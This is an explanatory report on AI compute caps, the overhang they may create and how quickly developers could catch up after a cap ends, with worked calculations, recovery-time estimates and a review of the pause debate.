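# Compute caps and the risk of sudden jumps in AI capability

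## What a compute cap limits and what counts as a sudden jump

A compute cap is a binding limit on the computing power that developers may use to build AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have discussed such caps as a way to slow the development of the most capable models and allow more time for safety work. The usual objection is that chips and methods keep improving under a cap, so developers become able to build more capable systems than the cap allows, and capability may jump when it ends. The strength of this objection depends mostly on how quickly a developer can catch up to where it would have been without the cap, and on whether the developer can end the cap on its own.

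### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training an AI model involves running an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, instead measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

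More training compute generally produces a more capable model, but how much more capable depends on the methods and the data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. Over the next two years, it buys enough chips for a run ten times as large, and its researchers find methods that get five times as much out of each operation (both figures are illustrative). A run of 10^27 FLOP with the new methods is equivalent to 5 × 10^27 FLOP with the old ones, so effective compute has grown fiftyfold. If every training run were capped at 10^26 FLOP, the developer could not do the larger run, but the new methods would still increase its effective compute fivefold.

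A cap written in FLOP therefore loosens as methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" and concede that innovation would soon make any fixed limit obsolete. They would have an expert panel revise the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. In the example above, the panel would have to cut the cap to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to keep effective compute constant.

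The count also usually excludes refinements made after the main training run, when developers train the model further on selected examples or users learn to prompt it better. These refinements take far less compute, but Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that many of them improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would.

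### Four things a cap can limit

The most familiar kind of cap limits the compute used in a single training run, for instance to 10^27 FLOP. It is simple to state, but it doesn't restrict most of a developer's work. The final training run takes only about 10% of research and development compute, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a 2026 Substack essay by felipecalerof. Most of the experiments researchers run to find better methods fall in the other 90%.

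A cap can instead limit the hardware that one actor holds or connects together. Regulatory proposals often mention 10^20 FLOP/s as a figure for a single cluster of chips. This limits only speed, so a developer can still use more total compute by training for longer, unless the rule also limits how long a run may last. A cluster running at a constant 10^20 FLOP/s completes 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in thirty days.

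Production quotas at chip factories, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include among their tools, limit the world's stock of installed AI chips. A quota takes effect slowly because existing chips keep working. Lifting it also takes effect slowly, because manufacturers must build additional chips before anyone can train on them.

The newest proposals limit the share of compute, or of time, that a company spends on making its models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5% for capability research. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause. One weakness of a percentage cap is that a company that doubles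 its chips also doubles the compute it can use for capability research. felipecalerof would instead cap the absolute amount of research compute, tax it progressively below the cap, and keep a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

Most of the compute figures that legislators have written into law so far are reporting thresholds, which trigger duties but don't limit training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against intrusion and report serious incidents. The provider may still train the model, and may later train one a hundred times larger. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January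 2025. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using such thresholds as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Because these thresholds hold back little or no capability, repealing one would not cause capability to rebound.

### Measuring a jump

For its survey of past technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts measured how sudden an advance was in years of progress at the earlier rate. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the device represents a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred years or more large. It calls a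 discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

The group examined 38 trends, mostly ones where someone already suspected a jump. Twenty of them had at least one substantial discontinuity, and ten events produced a large and robust one. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy released per weight of explosive. Two well-known cases from AI showed no jump of more than ten years of progress: the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and the error rate in image recognition at the arrival of AlexNet, the neural network that won the field's main competition in 2012. The AlexNet comparison rests on only two earlier years of results.

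How big a jump looks depends on the curve one extrapolates. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Growth can thus be very fast and still continuous, as long as each step fits the earlier acceleration. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous "takeoff" (the passage to AI far beyond human ability) from a fast, continuous one on similar grounds, and uses world economic output over 10,000 years as its example of hyperbolic growth. A software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods on a roughly fixed chip stock and each generation speeds up the next, could be extremely fast without any discontinuity.

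Whether progress looks sudden also depends on how it is scored. Pistillo and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero in arithmetic, and that scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The counterargument is that for many tasks only the right answer is useful.

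The AI Impacts measure can miss a jump that follows the lifting of a compute cap. It subtracts the years that actually passed, so a century of standstill followed by a century's worth of progress in one day does not count as a discontinuity. Suppose a cap freezes capability for two years and the developer then returns to its old trend line within three months. By this measure, there is no discontinuity, because two and a quarter years of progress took two and a quarter years. But the people who have to cope with the new systems see all of that progress arrive in three months, at nine times the usual rate. When a constraint has just ended, it makes more sense to start the clock at that moment. A sudden jump here means progress in a short period that would have taken much longer on the earlier trend. The ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges, but for AI two years' worth of progress would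 be enough.

### Why a jump would matter

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares steady progress over two years with no progress for two years followed by a sudden jump of the same total size. Both paths reach the same level on the same day, but only the steady one gives people time with the systems in between.

Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* that a sudden jump in capability makes AI systems harder to correct. Developers have less time to evaluate how a system behaves, choose a correction and apply it. When progress is gradual, they can also use well-tested AI systems to help correct the next generation, which is only modestly stronger. After a jump, they have no trusted system of nearly the same strength. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a similar point about society, arguing that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time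 to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

AI Impacts adds that extra time is most valuable shortly before very dangerous capabilities appear, because safety researchers then have the strongest models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. But slower progress through this period also gives thieves longer to steal a model, as felipecalerof observes, so the extra months help only if somebody does useful work in them.

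### Latent capability, overhang and recovery time

Latent capability is capability that a developer could reach with its existing resources and knowledge but does not, either because a constraint prevents it or because it chooses not to. The overhang is the gap between the capability in use and the latent capability. AI Impacts suggests measuring this gap in factors of ten of training compute.

The capped developer from the earlier example trains at an effective 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it has bought the additional chips anyway and uses them to serve customers, it could reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the overhang is a factor of ten. If the cap discouraged it from buying them, it has no overhang in this sense, although it is just as far behind where it would have been without the cap.

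The two cases differ in recovery time, which is the time a developer needs after a constraint ends to reach the level it would have had without the constraint. A developer that already has the chips needs perhaps the length of one training run, but one that must order chips and build data centres may need years. Even with ample hardware, the recovery may be incomplete, because developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next. AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did a run of 10^27 FLOP the year before.

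Compute caps are only one source of latent capability. Withholding a finished model from release is another, because the developer already has the capability and the public gets it as soon as the developer switches on access. The developer's researchers keep learning from the model in the meantime, so halting releases slows the underlying progress much less than halting training does. A waiting period on internal use has a similar effect inside the company. AI Futures Project suggests restricting companies to using models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research. When such a rule lapses, the company already has newer models that it can start using for research.

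Developers may also know of techniques that they are not allowed to use. AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. It gives a ban on long chains of reasoning that humans cannot interpret as one example of a safety measure that reduces efficiency. Such an agreement leaves a tenfold overhang in effective compute, which a company could exploit by training a single model with the prohibited techniques.

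The developer does not have to wait for a chip factory in any of these cases, and often does not have to wait for permission either. Withdrawal means that a party stops complying with a cap, openly or in secret. The response window is the time other parties have to detect a withdrawal and respond before it gives the withdrawing party a decisive lead.

### How the question arose

In a document from early 2023, OpenAI raised both the idea of limiting compute and the worry about overhang. It wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. In another passage, quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, it argued that building AGI (AI generally smarter than humans) sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

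On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, responded to the sentence about limiting compute with "That point is now." Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. Nine days after publishing it, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to systems already on the market, so chip makers and most researchers would have carried on as before.

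Belrose's objection focused on chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years. *AI pause will likely backfire* estimated that if this trend continued during a pause, hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, and a sudden end to the pause would release the whole gain at once. For the six months that the letter requested, the same calculation gives a speed gain of only about 15%, so on hardware prices alone the objection applies far more to long pauses than to short ones. felipecalerof objects to a six-month pause for a different reason, which is that it gives researchers extra time now, when they know little about the danger, and none later, when they would know more.

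The six months passed without a pause, and the debate resumed in 2026. Anthropic called for a workable option to slow down, and said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a pause "literally impossible". In late July, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) set these calls against the economic and geopolitical stakes,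 including what it described as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

AI Futures Project had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an international agreement. It produced its domestic rules about a week after the statement. The signatories had written about pacing "automated AI development", and the rules reflect that concern. In 2023 the campaigners wanted to stop ever larger training runs, but by 2026 the worry was that AI systems would do the research themselves, which could let a company advance a long way on the chips it already had.

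## Theory: when a cap prevents a jump and when it postpones one

*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, describes two paths a developer could follow if it stops doing larger training runs and later starts again. Under a resumption model, progress continues from where it stopped, at its old rate. A two-year halt leaves the developer permanently two years behind where it would have been, and there is no jump when the halt ends. Under a catch-up model, an underlying curve keeps rising during the halt as chips improve and researchers find better methods, and the developer returns to that curve afterwards. The halt causes no lasting delay, but the developer makes all the missed progress in the time it takes to catch up.

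If a developer that is ahead of its rivals pauses alone, then under resumption it loses a month of its lead for every month it waits, but under catch-up it regains the lead once it has recovered.

AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two but does not know where. One thought experiment is a training run of GPT-4's size in 2018, five years before GPT-4 appeared. If the resulting model would have been only slightly weaker than GPT-4, capability depends mostly on compute, and a developer can catch up after a pause by buying more of it. If the model would have been much weaker, developers also need methods and experience that take time to acquire.

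Progress in AI also leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, generate useful data and speed up research. A developer that pauses misses some of these benefits, so AI Impacts thinks full catch-up is less realistic than the simple model implies. An alarming new capability could slow progress by provoking regulation, but AI Impacts judges that on balance the feedback speeds progress up.

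Even under the catch-up model, a jump happens only if the cap ends abruptly or somebody evades it. A government might let the cap expire, a court might strike it down, or a foreign rival's advance might frighten politicians into repealing it. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

### How recovery time sets the pace

A short calculation shows how strongly a jump depends on recovery time. Compute grows multiplicatively, so the calculation uses logarithms. Let g be the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute on the pre-cap trend, T the length of the cap in years, R the recovery time in years, and s the share of trend growth that the cap blocks. A cap that stops all growth has s = 1. A cap on training compute alone has a lower s because methods keep improving. Even very restrictive caps would have ruled out only about half of the innovations that *Compute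 Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued.

Over T years, the trend line rises by gT. The cap blocks sgT of this, so the developer is sgT below the line when the cap ends. The line rises by another gR during the R years of recovery, so the developer has to gain gR + sgT to reach it. Dividing by R gives a yearly growth rate of g(1 + sT/R), which is 1 + sT/R times the trend rate. The calculation assumes that available compute and algorithms kept growing at their old rates throughout.

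Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The first figure matches the trend for frontier language models since 2020 in *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The second is an illustrative round number. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and training compute's share of that growth in logarithmic terms, s, is about 0.59 (ln 5 / ln 15). Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is four- to sixfold a year, which would put s between 0.56 and 0.62.

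If a cap freezes training compute for two years, better methods still multiply effective compute by nine. The trend would have multiplied it by 225, so the developer ends up a factor of 25 below trend. To return to trend within six months after the freeze, the developer would have to increase effective compute about 97-fold, compared with about fourfold on trend. That is an exponential growth rate 3.4 times the trend rate. If recovery takes two years, the growth rate is only 1.6 times the trend rate.

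The extra progress is the same in both cases, about 1.2 years' worth (s times T), but a shorter recovery fits it into less time. A year's worth of trend progress takes three and a half months during the fast recovery and seven and a half during the slow one. Only the ratio of T to R matters for the rate, so a six-month cap with a six-month recovery produces the same 1.6 times the trend rate as a two-year cap with a two-year recovery, though for a shorter time. Growth stays below twice the trend rate only if R is longer than sT, which is 14 months in the example.

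The same calculation covers incomplete recovery. If the developer regains a fraction r of what it lost, it grows at 1 + rsT/R times the trend rate and stays (1 − r)sT years behind permanently. The resumption model is the case r = 0, and full catch-up is the case r = 1. A lower r therefore means a longer lasting delay and a smaller jump after the cap. A developer that regains half of its loss within six months grows at about 2.2 times the trend rate and remains seven months behind.

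### A pause that ends in partial catch-up

In the example, the developer returns to its old line through much larger training runs. More compute for research could also bring it part of the way back. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models this second route for a company whose AI systems speed up its research. The company's compute doubles every six months whether or not it pauses. Its research speed rises with the square root of the compute it devotes to research, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. At full speed, it needs 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

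If this company pauses for the first 12 months, its compute quadruples while it waits, so it resumes at twice the full-speed pace. This advantage shrinks over time because an additional year of accumulated compute matters less later. By Gan's equations, the company covers the remaining distance in about 11 months instead of 18, so with the pause included it finishes about five months late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same model and concludes more generally that a paused company reaches every later capability level with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

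Gan finds that a pause followed by such a catch-up can make the world safer, even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause. He separates the danger of having a model of a given strength in use, which adds up each month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability increases. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits with a fairly harmless model and later spends less time with dangerous ones. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk, because the model in use during the wait is already dangerous.

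This result assumes that covering a stretch of capability quickly is no more dangerous than covering it slowly. People who fear a jump believe that danger rises more than proportionally with speed, in which case faster catch-up could add risk. Gan identifies this as the worry about overhang. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how danger varies with speed, so the 4.7 points mainly show that catching up quickly doesn't necessarily add risk.

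### What keeps growing under the cap

The factor of 25 in the worked example holds only if someone keeps buying chips at the old pace and the developer can use them all when the cap ends. Whether both happen depends on what else the cap restricts.

Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, mostly because developers spend more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training runs rises about 3.5-fold a year, and computing performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates account for the fivefold growth. If a cap leads developers to hold their budgets flat, the compute they can buy grows only as performance per dollar improves. Over two years, it would grow by a factor of 2.2 at the recent rate, or about 1.7 at the older rate of roughly 1.3-fold a year that *AI pause will likely backfire* relies on.

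A developer that uses up this smaller gain within half a year, while its ordinary growth resumes, grows at 1.4 to 1.6 times the trend rate, compared with 3.4 times if the chips were already in its data centres. It also remains eleven or twelve months behind its old trend line until it can spend enough to catch up. The same two-year cap on training runs can therefore lead to a sharp jump or to a lasting delay with a small jump, depending on whether companies kept filling data centres during the cap.

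*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the worry with an extreme case, in which the world bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, and once it ends, capabilities rise very fast until they return to their previous trend. But five years of hardware progress would improve performance per dollar by a factor of four to seven, while returning to the illustrative trend would take a factor of about 760,000. Cheaper hardware alone would therefore supply six to nine months of trend growth.

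A cap on how companies use their chips leaves more room for a sudden jump when it ends than a cap on how many chips they hold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies devote at most 15% of their compute to making models more capable. The paper's example company devotes 64% to this. Under the cap, it would keep all its chips, go on buying more, and use them for customers and safety research. Once the cap lapsed, it could more than quadruple its compute for capability research almost at once, even before counting new chips. It would still lack the results of the experiments it had not run. The paper roughly estimates that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and it proposes that governments use that year to set up something more durable.

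As AI Impacts points out, restrictions that make compute more expensive create no overhang, because companies never buy the extra chips. Slowing the spread of ideas doesn't create an overhang either.

Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research into algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to compute, so any compute that escapes a restriction becomes more potent as methods improve. If methods improve at the illustrative rate of threefold a year, a hidden cluster that is too small to matter when a cap begins can do as much two years later as a cluster nine times its size could at the start. This concerns withdrawal more than recovery, because the owner of such a cluster does not have to wait for the cap to end.

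A cap might even speed up algorithmic progress. Developers who can't use more compute might look harder for ways to do more with what they have, and some of what they found might also work at larger scale. If efficiency grew fourfold a year under the cap instead of threefold, a developer that then regained all its compute would pass its old trend line by a factor of about 1.8. AI Impacts doubts this. It asks why developers would not already be pursuing such techniques, and notes that some improvements only become possible or worthwhile at larger scale. The second point suggests that a cap would slow the search for better methods somewhat, which would raise s. If a cap halved the logarithmic growth of efficiency, s would be about 0.8 in the example. But researchers would still have to make the missing discoveries after the cap ended, so recovering this part of the loss would take longer than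 putting idle chips back to use.

### Comparing constraints by recovery time

When a constraint ends, recovery can take from a few days to several years, depending on what the developer still lacks. Epoch AI has estimated the lead times for obtaining more compute, from renting chips to building a factory that makes them. The table below adds three constraints for which the developer already has what it needs, and applies each recovery time to the two-year cap in the worked example. A new training run would add some months to the lead times for hardware.

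| What the developer still needs | Recovery time | Basis of the figure | Growth as a multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to release a finished model | Days | Judgment | Immediate jump for the public |
| Permission to use a known technique | One training run, perhaps 3 to 6 months | Judgment | 5.8 to 3.4 |
| Permission to train on chips it already has | One training run, perhaps 3 to 6 months | Judgment | 5.8 to 3.4 |
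| Rented chips | Almost none beyond the training run | Estimate from cloud providers' booking terms | 5.8 to 3.4 |
| Tens of thousands of purchased chips | About half a year | Estimate from reported delivery times | 3.4 |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years | Estimate from past projects | 2.2 to 1.6 |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | 2 to 3 years | Estimate, at the low end of past projects | 1.6 to 1.4 |
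| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Estimate from equipment delivery times | 1.6 |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Estimate that includes permits | 1.3 to 1.2 |

The multiples compare recovery times assuming that the developer loses and regains the same factor of 25 in each case. Real constraints differ in what they hold back. For instance, renting covers only runs that cost up to tens of millions of dollars, and using a prohibited technique regains only the efficiency lost to the prohibition.

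When a company withholds a release, the multiple depends on whose progress we measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats release delays separately from limits on a company's inputs, because only the limits slow the growth of capabilities. A release delay therefore leaves s close to zero for the developer. For everyone outside the company, s is one during the delay and R is close to zero, so they see six months of progress in a day when a six-month delay ends.

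The hardware figures combine observation and judgment. Meta took six months to expand a research cluster by 10,000 chips. Factory construction in the United States took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits, which could add several more years. From such cases, Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes four to five years. For a power plant, it chose two to three years, the low end of a historical range of two to six, because strong demand might speed up construction.

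Developers can shorten these times greatly when they hurry. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre with over 100,000 chips in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. If a developer recovered from the two-year cap that fast, it would grow at 4.6 times the trend rate. Developers would have strong reasons to hurry after a cap ends, and they could prepare the site, permits and power supply during the cap unless it also covered construction.

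Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute lengthens lead times by about a year. If so, a developer that has to build new hardware will take longer to recover from a longer cap. A developer that has fallen behind by a factor of 25 in compute would need an additional 1.4 years, and would catch up at about 1.85 times the trend rate. A longer cap would increase the backlog and the lead time in proportion, so the multiple would stay about the same. Epoch AI also thinks it plausible that the true delay is only half as long or less. If each tenfold increase added four months, the multiple would be about 3.5. Neither figure applies to a developer that has stockpiled chips, because its backlog grows as the cap continues but its recovery time hardly changes.

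### Raising a cap in steps

A government can also make the recovery after a cap slower than the hardware would allow. AI Impacts recommends thinking in advance about how a cap will end, and suggests raising it gradually or requiring safety audits of training runs instead of letting the cap simply expire.

A cap of 10^26 FLOP might last two years while available compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If the government then removes it outright and the developer catches up in half a year, the next model uses about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 56 times as much as the last one, and nobody has seen a model of intermediate size. If the government instead raises the cap fivefold at the end of each six months, the developer trains models with 5 × 10^26, 2.5 × 10^27, 1.25 × 10^28 and 6.25 × 10^28 FLOP, and returns to the earlier compute trend after two years. Each step is as large as an ordinary year's growth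 in training compute. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, overall growth during the catch-up is 1.6 times the trend rate, compared with 3.4 times when the cap is removed outright.

Smaller steps also help if a dangerous capability appears at around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer that leaps straight to 5.6 × 10^27 would discover it in a model already well past that point, while one that goes step by step would discover it in a model only slightly past it and could compare that model with one just below. The government can also stop raising the cap if a test goes badly, which it can't do once it has removed the cap.

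Governments can partly decide whether progress resumes or catches up. If the government raised the ceiling fivefold only once a year, the developer would never catch up. Its compute would grow at the old rate from a lower starting point, as in the resumption model, and there would be no jump. Gan describes an equivalent rule for research compute. In his scenario, a company that resumes after a one-year pause has four times as many chips, so it can follow its original path by giving research one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Every milestone arrives a year late, and the company can use the chips this frees up for customers or safety research.

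Under a slow schedule, latent capability may grow faster than the ceiling. A ceiling that doubles every 18 months rises by about 59% a year. If the compute available for training keeps growing fivefold a year, the gap between the compute a developer uses and the compute it could use triples every year, even though progress looks orderly from outside. If budgets stay flat and only performance per dollar improves, the same ceiling rises slightly faster than available compute, and the gap slowly closes. In the first case, a developer that withdraws from the agreement can still make the whole jump at once. Raising a cap in steps protects against a sudden lifting of the cap but not against withdrawal, and it prolongs the temptation to withdraw.

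Developers may take smaller steps even without a rule. Epoch AI expects investors to split a thousandfold increase in compute into tenfold stages and check the returns after each, because a mistake would be extremely expensive. The second phase of Colossus alone required nearly $10 billion of hardware. Researchers also want to see how a method behaves at one scale before they build much larger infrastructure around it. These reasons for caution are much weaker when a company already owns the chips and has been using them to serve customers, because the next run then requires little new investment.

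Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar distinction in political terms. He considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later "in a worse position", but he is more open to pacing, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it as security and institutions improve. He compares this to flattening a curve. The arithmetic supports the distinction only if the slower pace also slows chip accumulation, or if the return to full speed is gradual.

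### The debate over pauses and fast takeoff

In September 2023, an online forum held a week of debate on pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. It lists compute overhang as one reason why a short pause might leave the world worse off than before.

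*AI pause will likely backfire* was the debate's main statement of the overhang argument. Belrose argues that progress is gradual by default, because each further improvement in a neural network takes a larger increase in compute. Stopping hardware research would be politically much harder than stopping AI training, since people also use the chips for games, science and business. When a pause ended, developers could use all the hardware gains made during it at once, which might make one or a few AI systems much more capable within a short time.

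Under the formula, the hardware part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Belrose estimates that hardware would improve 16-fold over ten years and 256-fold over twenty, which is equal to about one and two years of growth in effective compute at the illustrative rate. A shorter pause would lead to a large jump only if developers also kept accumulating chips. Belrose also notes that existing models would become more useful during a pause, because cheaper hardware would let them work longer on each problem. That would reduce the jump at the end, since people would already be used to part of the gain.

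She anticipates the proposal to phase out a pause and replies that the hardware available for legal training would still improve faster than it would have done without the pause. This is correct, since 1 + sT/R is always above one, but the effect can be small. If a government spread the recovery from a two-year cap over five years, growth would be about 1.24 times the trend rate. Her better objection is that governments may fail to phase a pause out carefully. She expects bitter disputes over when to end a pause, and expects progress in countries outside it to limit how long it can last. A government that lifts a cap because a foreign rival is catching up has little reason to do so slowly.

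A reply written in August 2023 disputes the assumption that a pause would stop only the largest training runs and leave everything else unchanged. If developers couldn't train larger models, they would have less reason to order chips, fund research and build data centres. Chip makers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these activities have to happen in sequence, so nobody could complete them quickly after the pause just by spending more money. The author saw the chip shortage at the time as strong evidence that developers would be unable to scale up suddenly.

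If this reply is right, r is smaller, because less accumulates during the pause, and R is larger, because what is missing takes longer to obtain. Both changes reduce the jump and increase the lasting delay. The chip shortage supports a larger R, because a developer that has to queue for chips can't recover in a few months. It is weaker evidence for a smaller r, because chip makers with a long backlog of orders may keep delivering throughout a pause, and the chips will be there when it ends.

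The reply also considers how fast a jump would have to be to do harm. Many people who worry about overhang expect the valuable period shortly before AI exceeds human abilities to last only a couple of years even without a pause. A pause would shorten that period only if developers used up the overhang faster than that, perhaps within months. The worked example supports this, since the two-year recovery leaves about 60% of the usual time at each level of capability and the half-year recovery leaves about 30%.

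The reply was that demand for chips extends beyond the few developers training the largest models. People would keep buying chips to play games and run existing models, so hardware would keep improving during a pause. One participant calculated that three years of new chips would multiply the compute a given budget buys by 64, better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and larger budgets would contribute a factor of 8, for a combined factor of about 32,000.

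This total is much too high, since three years of uninterrupted growth at the illustrative rates would multiply effective compute by only about 3,400. At Epoch AI's measured rate, three years of progress in performance per dollar give a factor of 3.3, far below 64. And if the pause covers only the largest training runs, developers use the better algorithms in the smaller runs still allowed, so the algorithms add little to the jump at the end. That leaves 3.3 times 8, or about 26. This is still more than a year of trend growth, and a developer that regained it in six months would grow at about 3.4 times the trend rate. The rejoinder therefore holds with the smaller number, as long as the larger budgets went into chips during the pause. If companies only start to spend more once it ends, they have to wait for delivery and construction.

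The two sides mostly had different pauses in mind. The reply fits a pause that removes much of the reason to buy chips, such as a broad halt to AI development or a limit on chip production, while the rejoinder fits a cap on the largest training runs, which leaves companies free to expand their services. The newer proposals to move compute from research to customers are closer to the second kind, because companies could still use every chip they can buy. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little or no compute overhang now, because developers have found the necessary techniques about as early as the hardware allowed and keep running short of chips and infrastructure. If he is right, nearly all of the overhang after a future cap would be compute that companies had accumulated during the cap.

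Capabilities can reach a dangerous level while a cap is still in place. Participants in the same debate pointed out that if a pause began shortly before that level, better methods might gradually carry developers past it during the pause, without any stored compute. At the illustrative threefold rate, better methods alone would increase effective compute 25-fold in just under three years. How long a fixed cap protects anyone therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve when developers can't use more compute.

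## Measurements: how much progress continues under a cap

Researchers find better algorithms mostly by running experiments, which use compute, so a strict enough cap would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of larger models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to measure how strict the cap would have to be. He took improvements that developers had adopted and asked which ones researchers could have found with less compute.

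### What past improvements cost to find

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models are openly available, and their developers documented the training in detail. All 36 innovations concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They include new model designs, data filters, more compact number formats and ways to spread training over thousands of chips.

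For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because one figure can be large when the other is small. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a way to divide a model's memory needs among many chips, took hardly any operations but used hardware as fast as about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could test them without training a whole model.

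Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Most policy proposals set far looser caps than these. The innovation that used the most compute, a method for predicting several words at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped any of the 36.

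A strict cap would have allowed mostly older innovations. By a count of the paper's table, a limit of 10^21 FLOP would have permitted 18 of the 36 innovations. These were 12 of the 15 from before 2022 but only 6 of the 21 since then, with none of the eight from 2024. Adding the limit of eight H100s would have left about a third of the 36, because several methods that take few operations are useful only on large clusters.

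Among algorithmic innovations that took more than negligible compute to develop, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train leading models in 2025. Part of the growth is probably because researchers used more hardware when it was available. Under a cap, they might have found the same methods with smaller experiments.

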